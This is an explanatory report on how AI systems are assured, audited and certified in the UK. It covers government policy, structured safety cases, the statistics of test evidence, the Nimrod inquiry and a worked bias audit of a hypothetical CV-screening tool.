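# AI assurance in the UK: how deployed AI systems are audited and certified, and whether it reduces harm

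## What AI assurance is and how the UK came to rely on it

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines AI assurance as the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. The term "assurance" originated in accountancy and spread to cyber security and quality management before it was applied to AI. AI assurance includes a software company testing its own product for bias, a consultancy reviewing how a bank governs its algorithms, and an independent body issuing a certificate.

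The UK uses AI assurance for some of the purposes that a general AI law might otherwise serve. The government has left existing regulators to apply broad principles in their own sectors, and it relies on assurance to show whether a given system meets them. Supporters often compare assurance to financial audit. BCS, the professional body for computing, does so on its web page *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, where an assurance professional independently tests an AI system against agreed standards just as an auditor independently verifies a company's accounts. The comparison is helpful but limited, because accountants have long had agreed rules for what a set of accounts should contain, whereas the government acknowledged in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) that technical standards for AI are still developing.

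### Measuring, evaluating and communicating

Suppose an employer in the UK receives more job applications than its recruiters can read. It buys CV-screening software that reads each CV, scores it against the job description and passes the highest-scoring applicants to a recruiter. The company that built the software is its developer, and the employer that uses it is the deployer.

The government uses "measure" to mean gathering data on how a system functions. For example, an assessor could run several thousand old applications through a hiring tool and might find that it passes on 30% of the men and 21% of the women. Some of the evidence will be qualitative, such as the developer's notes on where the tool's training data came from, or recruiters' accounts of whether they ever look at applicants below the cut-off.

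Deciding whether the employer should use the tool also requires evaluation, the step from data such as those percentages to a judgement about risk. The assessor makes that judgement against a benchmark in a standard, guidance from a regulator, or the law. Under the Equality Act 2010, a gap between men and women can amount to indirect discrimination unless the employer shows that its method is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. So the assessor would want to know whether the score helps predict job performance, and whether another way of scoring would do as well with a smaller gap. In its 2024 guide, the UK government poses the question "Is some bias acceptable?" to anyone planning a bias audit and points to technical standards for help with the answer, but two competent assessors could still disagree about the same data.

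Communicating means getting the findings to the people who need them. The employer's directors may receive a full report and its recruiters a dashboard, while applicants see a short public statement. The government says communication may in the long term include certification. Every format leaves something out, and a certificate leaves out the most, because a buyer who sees one learns that the tool passed but doesn't see the 30% and 21% figures.

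The guide describes a sample of techniques, including risk assessment, impact assessment, bias audit and compliance audit. It recommends combining several of them, with fewer for low-risk uses. Not all of them suit every system. Formal verification, for example, uses mathematical methods to establish that a system satisfies a specification. It is of little use to the employer, because nobody can write a specification of a good candidate.

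### Trust, and when it is justified

A hiring tool is trustworthy if it performs as people need it to when used for a given purpose on a given group of applicants. Trust is people's attitude towards the tool, and they can easily trust it too much or too little. Recruiters may rely on a tool that turns away good applicants because its vendor is well known, and may refuse a better one because they have read bad news about AI. The government wants assurance to produce "justified trust", in which people trust systems that deserve it and have been given good grounds for doing so. The trade association techUK draws the same distinction in *One year on* (2026), contrasting justified trust with "assumed confidence".

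Confidence in an AI tool is justified when it rests on evidence that would probably have looked different if the tool were bad. An employer that trusts the vendor's brochure and happens to have bought a fair tool is right about the tool, but its confidence is not justified, because it would have believed the brochure just as firmly had the tool been unfair. A good deal of what reassures people would fail this test. The UK government observes in its roadmap that, for the public, the organisation that does the assuring matters as much as the process it follows. A respected name can therefore raise confidence whether or not the work behind it was any good.

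### Who checks whom

Quality managers classify checks by the checker's relationship to the product. A software company that tests its own CV-screening tool is carrying out first-party assurance. An employer that tests the tool before buying it is carrying out second-party assurance, in which a customer checks its supplier. Third-party assurance comes from an organisation independent of both. The category depends on what the checker examines, so an employer that reviews its own hiring process, including the tool, is carrying out first-party assurance.

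The developer knows the tool best but has the most to gain if it passes. The employer knows the job and the applicants but may see little of how the software works. An outside firm has less at stake in the tool's success but depends on the others for information, which the UK government says companies sometimes withhold to protect commercial secrets or security. Third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the British assurance market, so the government has singled them out for support.

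Four further terms describe how a check gains authority. A standard is a published, agreed document that sets requirements or methods an assessor can check against. The UK government's guide states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". An audit checks a system or organisation against stated criteria and ends in a reported finding. Certification is a written statement by an independent body that something meets a standard. Accreditation confirms that the bodies doing this work are competent, impartial and consistent. In the UK, the national accreditation service, UKAS, assesses certification bodies and testing laboratories. In the full chain for the CV-screening tool, UKAS would accredit a certification body, which would check the developer against a standard and issue a certificate for the employer to rely on.

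A certificate may cover the tool itself, the developer's management system (its policies, roles and procedures for controlling risk), a procedure such as a bias audit, or the person who carried out the procedure. Readers need to check which, because a company with an orderly management system can still sell a tool that ranks women below men.

The distinction matters for British policy because the government has concentrated on vouching for the people who provide assurance. In its 2025 roadmap, it weighed three options: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms they work for. It chose to start with individuals because it judged the market too immature for the other two, and it left the certification of AI products out of scope. Some certificates of competence in AI assurance were already on sale, but no UKAS-accredited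 organisation issued them.

### From the 2021 roadmap to the Consortium

The policy dates from 2021, when the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that advised on data and AI, published a roadmap for building what it called an AI assurance ecosystem. The idea acquired its present role in March 2023 with a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The white paper set out five principles for AI in every sector:

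- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

Existing regulators were to interpret these principles for their own fields. The UK government later described the principles as the "what" and assurance techniques and technical standards as the "how". This left a lot to be worked out through techniques and standards. Under the fairness principle, for example, the employer's CV-screening tool should not discriminate unfairly, but the principle doesn't specify how to test for discrimination or how large a gap between groups is too large.

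The guide that followed in February 2024 was written for companies that had never commissioned assurance. In November 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which by then ran the policy, published its first analysis of the market, which it valued at about £1 billion a year. *AI assurance the UK market and government actions DSIT report*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises the obstacles DSIT found. Potential buyers often understood neither the risks of AI nor the value of having someone check for those risks. Suppliers lacked an established quality infrastructure and information about new models. It was also harder for a firm to sell the same service in the UK and the United States, because what British officials call AI assurance falls largely under "AI risk management" in the United States.

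Responsibility for the policy also moved within government. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had become the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, and in January 2025 ministers announced that they would split the unit up. According to a written parliamentary answer by Murray (2025), then a DSIT minister, work on the responsible use of AI in the public sector joined the Government Digital Service, and work on the assurance market joined DSIT's AI Opportunities Unit. The move from a body named for ethics to one named for opportunities proves little about what the officials did, but it fits the emphasis on growth in the documents that came next.

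The most important of these was the September 2025 roadmap, in which DSIT identified four barriers to a trusted third-party market: uncertain quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information, and too little joint research to keep pace with AI. DSIT promised a consortium to work towards a profession, a skills framework, a study of what information assessors need, and an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. The fund was due to take its first applications in spring 2026 but seems to have been delayed, since techUK's agenda for a meeting on 28 September included the fund's priorities "as it opens for applications".

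The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium launched in June 2026 (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, 9 June 2026). DSIT convened it to lay the foundations of an assurance profession, and BCS leads it for an initial period of one year. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the founding members.

### The abolition of DSIT

In July 2026, about six weeks after the launch, the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT, the department that had convened the Consortium, and divided its functions among other ministries. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now attends cabinet, which no earlier holder of the brief had done, according to *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026).

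Narayan is a joint minister in the Cabinet Office and the enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), although the move is sometimes taken as a transfer to the Cabinet Office alone. The UK government's fact sheet on the reorganisation, *Machinery of Government changes*, assigns AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that BIST received AI growth, investment and infrastructure. The parliamentary record shows Narayan acting for both departments in October 2026, making a statement on AI security from the Cabinet Office on 12 October and answering a question about AI and economic growth for BIST two weeks later.

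It is less clear who now sponsors assurance policy. The fact sheet does not mention assurance. In July Penketh, head of policy development at BCS, which leads the Consortium, wrote in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that BCS was still "awaiting official confirmation" of which department would be responsible for the Consortium. In September, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026), ministers told a House of Commons committee that a small number of policy areas still had no permanent department, and that they expected to finish assigning them by the end of the month. techUK's notice for the meeting on 28 September still described the Consortium as supported by DSIT.

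BIST is the most likely sponsor because it is responsible for AI growth and innovation, the side of AI policy that DSIT's assurance staff had been working on. This is an inference, and the Cabinet Office, which is responsible for overall AI strategy, could be the sponsor instead. The uncertainty matters because the Consortium's first year ends in mid-2027, and its voluntary code and frameworks will need a department willing to give them government backing.

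### Where the AI Security Institute fits

The AI Security Institute, the best-known British body that tests AI, plays only a small part in AI assurance. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute to study the risks of the most advanced systems. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it in February 2025. Kyle (2025) wrote to the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks or commit fraud.

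Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the Institute has more than 100 technical specialists. It examines powerful models before their developers release them, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026. Narayan also described talks with the developers and the US government to keep the Institute's access to unreleased models.

Assurance, as the roadmap and the Consortium treat it, mostly concerns AI in ordinary use, and most suppliers are private firms. The CV-screening tool shows why the UK might want both assurance and the Institute's testing. The tool might run on a general-purpose language model from a large AI company, and the Institute may have tested that model for its ability to help with a cyber-attack. The employer could not use those results to judge whether the tool ranks women below men, which depends on the instructions that the tool's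 developer gave the model, the job description, the cut-off score and the people who apply. Checking that would require a bias audit, which would not cover cyber-attacks.

The boundary between the Institute's work and the rest of AI assurance is blurred. The 2024 guide presented the Institute as part of the wider assurance ecosystem, and the roadmap's innovation fund is meant for methods of dealing with highly capable AI, which is close to the Institute's own work. techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* names the Institute and the National Physical Laboratory as anchors of the roadmap's work on innovation and measurement. If BIST does sponsor assurance, different departments are now responsible for assurance and for the Institute.

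### Two aims

British policy gives assurance two purposes. One is to promote the use of AI and, through it, economic growth. At the Consortium's launch, Narayan argued that people need to be able to trust AI if they are to "seize the benefits" it offers. The reasoning is that assurance builds confidence in AI, confidence leads to adoption, and adoption leads to growth, with the assurance industry itself adding further growth. *Artificial Intelligence* (Spencer and Narayan, 2026), a written parliamentary question and its answer, gives the government's estimate that AI adoption and data investment could add the equivalent of £55 billion to £140 billion to the UK's annual output in 2030. The government called its own estimates "hugely uncertain".

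Assurance is also meant to reduce harm. BCS says it "helps to reduce risk, prevent harm and build trust". The idea is that an assessor finds a fault, someone with the power to act repairs or withdraws the system, and fewer people suffer. The foreword to the 2025 roadmap gives figures for the size of the assurance market and a projection for 2035, but no comparable figure for harm avoided.

In the CV-screening example, assurance could achieve either aim without the other. The employer might be reassured by a favourable report on the developer's management system and buy the tool, even though nobody had compared its results for men and women. Adoption would rise, but the rejected women would be no better off. If an auditor did find a gap between the results for men and women, the employer might drop the tool. The developer would lose a sale, and harm would fall only if the employer's recruiters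 treated women more fairly than the software had. Poor assurance could also make matters worse. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm.

Both aims advance when the auditor finds the gap, the developer fixes it and the employer keeps the improved tool. The government's idea of justified trust assumes that this is what usually happens. That requires bad findings to lower confidence as readily as good ones raise it, and someone to act on the bad findings. Sales of assurance services and rates of AI adoption don't measure whether this is happening, because both would rise just as much if the auditor missed the gap.

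## Arguing that a system is safe enough: assurance cases

An assurance case is a written, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system will work as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment" (Assurance Case Working Group, *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard*, 2021). For a CV-screening tool, the evidence might include test results, the developer's notes on its training data and interviews with recruiters. The argument has to show how this evidence supports a decision to use the tool. When the argument concerns safety, engineers usually call it a safety case.

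The method is older than AI assurance. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and new defence, nuclear and rail systems in the UK need one before entering service. *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a NASA report, identifies the explicit argument as the main difference between assurance cases and assurance by standards. A standard mostly specifies which evidence to produce, whereas whoever writes a case must also explain why that evidence is enough. Assurance cases are attractive for AI because many of the technical standards do not exist yet.

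### From evidence to a claim

An assurance case starts with a top claim, the conclusion that readers will act on. A usable claim names the system, its use and the level of risk that counts as acceptable. "The tool is fair" would be a poor top claim because nobody could tell what evidence would refute it. The acceptable level of risk can be a fixed figure or a comparison. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the arguments found in AI safety cases and includes comparative ones. For example, an employer might argue that its tool is no worse than the recruiters who used to sift applications.

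The author then records the context, such as the software version and the people it will be used on. They break the top claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it. The author also relies on some statements without supporting them, called assumptions, and a false one can invalidate the case even if every test result is correct.

Two notations are commonly used to draw these arguments. One is claims-argument-evidence, which is associated with the London consultancy Adelard. A claim is a statement that someone could dispute, the evidence is a document or test result, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Authors sometimes leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyber-attack rests on evidence with no argument to connect them.

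Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, has more symbols. Rectangles hold claims, which GSN users call goals. Circles refer to evidence, parallelograms describe the reasoning that joins a claim to its sub-claims, and ovals marked "A" hold assumptions. A hollow diamond under a claim marks it as not yet supported. The rules forbid loops, so no claim can end up supporting itself. The Assurance Case Working Group acknowledges that the notation makes an argument easier to inspect but does not make it true.

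### A case for the CV-screening tool

Suppose the tool still shortlists 30% of men and 21% of women, and the employer wants to keep using it. To address the Equality Act's proportionality test, the employer might make the top claim that using version 4 of the tool, at the current cut-off score, is a proportionate way to shortlist applicants for its call-centre jobs in Britain. Three sub-claims could support this claim.

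| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption that joins them |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with higher scores do the job better | Managers' appraisals of 400 recent recruits, compared with their scores | The appraisals are fair, and the score would have predicted the performance of rejected applicants equally well |
| No practical alternative predicts performance as well with a smaller gap | The developer's trials of three other scoring methods | The developer tried the alternatives most likely to succeed |
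| Recruiters catch wrongful rejections | Records of recruiters reviewing a sample of low scorers | Recruiters form their own view of each CV and do not simply follow the score |

The first row is the weakest. The employer has appraisals only for people it hired, so it doesn't know how the women below the cut-off, whom the tool may have rejected unfairly, would have performed. The appraisals could also be biased. If managers give women lower ratings for the same work, a tool that marks women down will look accurate because its scores match their ratings.

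Appraising another 400 recruits would not solve either problem. The employer would learn more by interviewing a random sample of low scorers, without showing the interviewers their scores, and hiring those who do well. If someone other than the managers then judged their work and found them as good at the job as everyone else, that would be strong evidence against the first sub-claim. Drawing up the assurance case is useful here mainly because it shows the employer which test to run.

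### The York methods for machine learning

Most safety cases concern equipment that engineers designed to a specification. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data, so part of the argument has to be about the data. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a six-stage method at York for building a case for a machine-learning component while its developers are building the component itself:

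1. The team describes the whole system, the place where it will operate and the component's role in it. From the hazards of the system it works out what the component must do for the system to be safe.
2. The team turns those needs into requirements that it can measure, always including some for performance and some for robustness to unfamiliar inputs. Domain experts or simulations check that a model meeting the requirements really would be safe.
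3. The team specifies what data it needs and justifies the specification. It collects separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification, and checks them against the specification.
4. Developers train the model and test it on the internal test data.
5. The team verifies the model against the safety requirements, using the data it set aside for the purpose.
6. The team installs the model in the wider system and tests the two together.

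The team ends each stage by writing part of the safety argument, and may have to return to an earlier stage if a result is bad. A full AMLAS process includes 34 pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked example for a car's pedestrian emergency braking.

The second stage is hard because a requirement for the whole system has to be turned into one for the model. A car may need to recognise pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away, but a model that draws boxes on camera images does not identify crossings. In one of the York examples, the model's requirement is that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would hold the whole pedestrian. Someone then has to argue that boxes this accurate are good enough for the car to stop in time. The CV-screening tool presents the same difficulty, because "finds good candidates"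 has to become a score that software can calculate.

In the third stage, the data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate balance with a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men supplied 93.6% of its training data, although doctors would use it on both sexes. They illustrate accuracy with labels, the "right answers" from which a model learns. In a study of eye images, the same model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled their disagreements about the labels by discussion instead of by majority vote. The CV-screening tool's labels are managers' appraisals, which probably deserve more suspicion than a specialist's reading of an eye scan.

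AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples before release, and the user has to supply the safety requirements for the whole system. The resulting case includes an explicit assumption that those requirements are right. A model could therefore meet every requirement in the case and still cause harm because of what people do with its output.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to the whole system. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, which are requirements for the finished case more than steps for producing it. A balanced case treats safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity, and makes the trade-offs between them explicit. An integrated case connects the ethical, social and technical arguments so that a reader can trace one to another. A grounded case follows established safety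 practice, which includes considering context and matching effort to risk. The approach is meant to cover general-purpose models as well as narrow ones. For the CV-screening tool, it would include the recruiters who may never look below the cut-off and the applicants who cannot challenge a score, because a test of the model alone would miss both.

### How much a clean test record proves

Assurance cases for AI systems often rely heavily on testing, but a run of tests without a failure is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose the tool occasionally misreads a CV's layout and gives a qualified applicant a score of zero. The employer wants to claim that this happens to fewer than 1 in 1,000 applicants. An assessor runs *n* applications through the tool and finds no such failure.

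If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The assessor wants the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time, which means solving:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1 in 100. The employer's claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 failure-free trials, and a claim of 1 in 100,000 would need about 300,000. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound to roughly 1.6 in 1,000, and the assessor would then need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 in 1,000.

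The bound means that a tool with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse has at most about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure, not that there is a 95% chance that the tool is good enough. A run without failures is therefore good evidence, but only if the assessor reports every run. A developer that tests twenty versions, each with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, should expect one of them to pass by luck.

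The trials must also be independent and drawn from real use. An assessor who alters each of 60 CVs 50 times has 3,000 files but far fewer independent trials. Even a random sample can include too few people from a small group to give a tight bound for that group. If 1% of applicants have foreign qualifications, about 30 will appear in a sample of 3,000, and the bound for them is roughly 10%.

The rule applies only to failures that an assessor can count one at a time, so it does not cover a gap between men's and women's pass rates. Suppose the developer changes the tool and, in a new test on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, it passes 25% of each. The 95% margin of error on the difference is nearly four percentage points either way, so the real gap could be almost that large.

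These calculations apply only to one version of the tool and one population of users. If the developer replaces the underlying language model, the new version has had no trials. The old results may still be informative if the two versions behave alike, but that would need separate evidence, because even a small update can cause a large change in behaviour.

A change in population invalidates the inference even when the software stays the same, because the overall failure rate is an average over the people who use it. Suppose the tool fails on 5% of applicants with foreign qualifications and on nobody else. If they make up 1% of applicants, the overall failure rate is 1 in 2,000. If the employer starts recruiting abroad and their share rises to 20%, the rate becomes 1 in 100. Hawkins and colleagues describe models for predicting deaths among intensive-care patients with Covid-19 that were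 highly sensitive to hospitals' admission criteria, which changed with demand for beds.

Engineers in other fields face the same restriction. A NASA study found that, to safely inspect fewer spaceflight hardware parts based on past results, inspectors would need at least about 5,000 earlier inspections and a manufacturing process that had not changed over time, according to ASNT's *NASA Explores Data-Driven Approach to Risk-Informed NDE for Spaceflight Hardware*. Few suppliers of AI software could promise such a stable process.

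### The Nimrod safety case

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to be approved. Critics of the method, including the American safety engineer Nancy Leveson, argue that this invites confirmation bias, with writers collecting evidence for the top claim and neglecting evidence against it. The most thoroughly investigated example is the safety case for a British military aircraft.

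On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed and reached a very hot pipe. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, completed the year before the accident. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

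The review's executive summary, available online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how the case failed. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases but left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". It did not tell the Ministry of Defence (MOD) the scale of this when it handed over the work. Those hazards included H73, the one that destroyed XV230, which the MOD's project team then rated "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without having read any of its reports.

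Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This argument from a clean record had the problem of change described above. Much of the record dated from before British Aerospace fitted permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, and the aircraft had since grown older and been used more heavily.

In a later speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said military safety cases had produced a culture of "paper safety". Outside consultants wrote them at great length, arguing that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. Few of the engineers and aircrew at the Nimrod's home base knew that the aircraft had one. He also warned about GSN, having seen diagrams yards long whose complexity gave readers false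 comfort.

The Nimrod accident supports the critics, but confirmation bias was only one of the causes. The analysts had recorded the fatal hazard. It remained because BAE concealed unfinished work, the MOD project team was careless and the adviser did not read the reports, all during years of budget cuts and reorganisation. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" and concluded that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. That is one investigator's judgement about what would have happened, and because the inquiry examined a safety case that had failed, it does not show how often safety cases succeed.

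### Challenge, counter-argument and upkeep

One reply to the critics is to have someone independent challenge the safety case. Appointing an independent adviser is not enough, since the Nimrod had one. The challenger needs to read the evidence, have the skill to dispute it and be free to refuse approval. Haddon-Cave endorsed a warning by Tim Kelly of York, one of the developers of GSN, that projects often have people who can write a safety case but lack people who can criticise one.

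Haddon-Cave's remedy is awkward for British AI policy, which promotes the use of outside firms. He wanted safety cases brought in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment, because consultants who had never seen an aircraft could not know how it was really used. Recruiters likewise know things about the CV-screening tool that an assurance firm does not. The two aims are compatible if the deployer and the developer write the case and an outside firm looks for flaws in it. A firm that writes the case for its client and then vouches for it would repeat the Nimrod arrangement in a worse form.

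Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename the documents "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming a system was safe. In a December 2009 statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009), he welcomed the MOD's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. But Feakins and colleagues report that the MOD later reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

A more systematic reply is to put the counter-arguments into the case. Engineers call a reason to doubt a claim, or to doubt the step from evidence to claim, a defeater. "Managers rate women lower for the same work" is a defeater for the first row of the CV-screening case. The author must answer each defeater with evidence, narrow the claim or leave the doubt visible. GSN has had symbols for this since 2021, and its standard recommends reviewing cases through argument and counter-argument. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance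 and Assurance Cases*, says authors should stop only when the argument is so thorough that no new information anyone can foresee would change the decision. But authors may list only the defeaters they can answer. Hunter, Cohen and colleagues (2024) have built a tool that prompts language models to suggest others, which helps only if people are willing to consider them.

Assurance cases also need updating after a system enters service. Engineers have traditionally written a case at the design stage to get a system approved. They have been reluctant to revise it later because, as *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) explains, needing to change the argument suggests that it was invalid to begin with. The paper describes an alternative at NASA, which is to choose indicators in advance and update the case as operating data comes in. NASA guidance (2025) for space-flight projects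 similarly describes an assurance case that evolves over the life of the project. The employer could similarly track monthly pass rates for men and women and reopen the case if the gap widens, the developer changes the model or the mix of applicants shifts.

Researchers disagree about when developers of the most advanced AI should start building a safety case. The AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have since published templates for them. Feakins and colleagues object that this kind of work concentrates on whether a finished model shows dangerous behaviour just before release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, and that tests such as firing birds at them are only part of the evidence. They fear that developers who start the safety case at the end will produce paper safety again.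 The objection also applies to ordinary deployers, but they will find it harder to act on. An employer that buys a finished CV-screening tool had no part in designing it and depends on the developer to explain how that was done.

### Do safety cases reduce harm?

Nobody knows whether assurance cases reduce harm. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. Two of the three helped develop the method, as co-authors of AMLAS and the BIG argument, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

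NASA has sponsored much of the existing research. *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (2015) collects twelve examples from different fields and reviews ways of evaluating a case. In a 2017 follow-up, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill asked what it would mean for assurance cases to "work". They identified seven claims that supporters make, including that cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better and make it clearer who is responsible for what. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that the study relied entirely on published literature, which contained very little systematic testing, and on interviews in which practitioners described their own experience. In their view, reports of large projects that succeeded with a safety case are little more than detailed anecdotes.

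Better studies would be hard to do because companies rarely publish their safety cases, and no manager will pay to assure the same system twice so that researchers can compare the results. Most other safety methods lack good evidence for the same reasons, so it is fair to compare safety cases with those methods. Preparing a safety case takes time and money even when people find no problems by doing it, and some engineers think the money would do more for safety if spent on alternatives such as more testing or compliance with a detailed standard.

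Interviews are a particularly weak guide to whether safety cases make systems safer. Engineers who have written a good safety case tend to feel that they understand their system better, and some surely do. But the people responsible for the RAF's Nimrod also felt reassured by its safety case before one of the aircraft exploded in 2006.

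## Testing and auditing a system in use

Most of the evidence in an assurance case for an AI system comes from a small set of techniques. DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* (June 2023) matches these techniques to the stages of a system's life, from first plans to retirement. Live operation is the only stage at which DSIT marked every technique as usable.

### What each technique involves

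A risk assessment starts with a description of the system, its purpose and the people who will use it. The assessor lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious each problem would be, and ranks them. The UK government counts damage to an organisation's reputation among these risks, so an employer could complete an assessment that mostly covers risks to itself. A better assessment would examine how recruiters use the CV-screening tool. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which proposes a procedure for independent audits, gives the example of a hiring tool that spreads candidates over several pages. If recruiters mostly contact people on the first page, a bias audit should measure who gets onto that page.

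An impact assessment forecasts a system's wider effects, for example on equality, human rights, data protection or the environment. The assessor uses the plans for the system and information about the people it will affect to describe the expected effects and ways to reduce the harmful ones. An employer using AI to sift job applications might predict that applicants will benefit from a shorter wait, then discover a year later that rejected applicants could find nobody to explain the decision. DSIT lists impact evaluation as a separate technique for examining what happened after a system was put in place.

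In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether an organisation follows its own policies, a regulation or the law. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* sets out a procedure in which the auditor first learns how the system works from a questionnaire or interviews. The organisation submits documents as evidence for each criterion, and the auditor checks that the documents are truthful, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation. The auditor then publishes a report stating which criteria the system met, and a certificate records whether it passed.

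The auditor can also either run the tests or check tests that the client ran. Checking is cheaper for a company with hundreds of algorithms, but it carries a greater risk of rubber-stamping. An audit also depends heavily on how its criteria are worded. The paper's own criteria for hiring tools, for example, require the company to disclose differences between groups but not to keep them small.

Performance testing needs a numerical requirement and a set of cases with known answers. The assessor runs the system on the cases and reports how often it was right. The employer could require the CV-screening tool to extract qualifications correctly from 99% of CVs, which is easy to test because a person can read the same CVs and check the results. Testing whether the tool picks good recruits is much harder, because the employer does not know how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

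In formal verification, the assessor usually uses software to look for a proof that a system meets a stated requirement for every possible input, including inputs no tester would have thought of. This cannot show that a recruitment tool picks good candidates. But if the employer specifies that the tool must never send a rejection until a recruiter has recorded a review, a proof could show that the tool meets that requirement, though not that the recruiter read the CV.

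Monitoring continues after release. It involves comparing the system's logs, complaints and results with limits chosen in advance, and investigating when a figure crosses one. In *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology in Washington, Bogen (2025) recommends defining acceptable results before any test. Otherwise, an employer could decide that any result was acceptable.

If the employer tests for a gap between two groups every month at the usual 5% significance level, a tool with no real gap still has a 46% chance of setting off at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46). A stricter significance level would produce fewer false alarms but allow a real gap to continue for longer.

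### A bias audit with numbers

A bias audit compares a system's results for different groups. For the CV-screening tool, the assessor needs each applicant's result and group, and the version of the tool and cut-off score in force at the time. The assessor also has to decide what counts as a favourable result, such as passing the cut-off, getting an interview or getting the job. A tool may look fair on one of these measures and unfair on another.

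Suppose the assessor chooses passing the cut-off and finds these results for two ethnic groups:

| | Applicants | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600 | 240 | 40% |
| Group B | 400 | 128 | 32% |

The impact ratio is the lower pass rate divided by the higher one, which here is 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.80. Under 1978 US guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. This tool is exactly at that threshold, and if one fewer person in group B had passed, its ratio would have been 0.794.

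The ratio is also only an estimate, because another 1,000 applicants would have produced a slightly different one. To find the margin of error, statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of:

√[(1 − 0.40)/240 + (1 − 0.32)/128] ≈ 0.088

Multiplying by 1.96, for a 95% interval, gives 0.173. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.80 × e^(−0.173) to 0.80 × e^(0.173), or from about 0.67 to 0.95. The tool's true ratio could therefore be above or below four-fifths. The data are still good evidence of some gap between the groups, because the interval does not include 1.

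More data would narrow the interval only slowly. If the true pass rates were 40% and 30%, a ratio of 0.75, the assessor would need about 7,700 applicants, in the same proportions, before an interval centred on 0.75 excluded 0.80. Many employers will never have that many applicants for one type of job.

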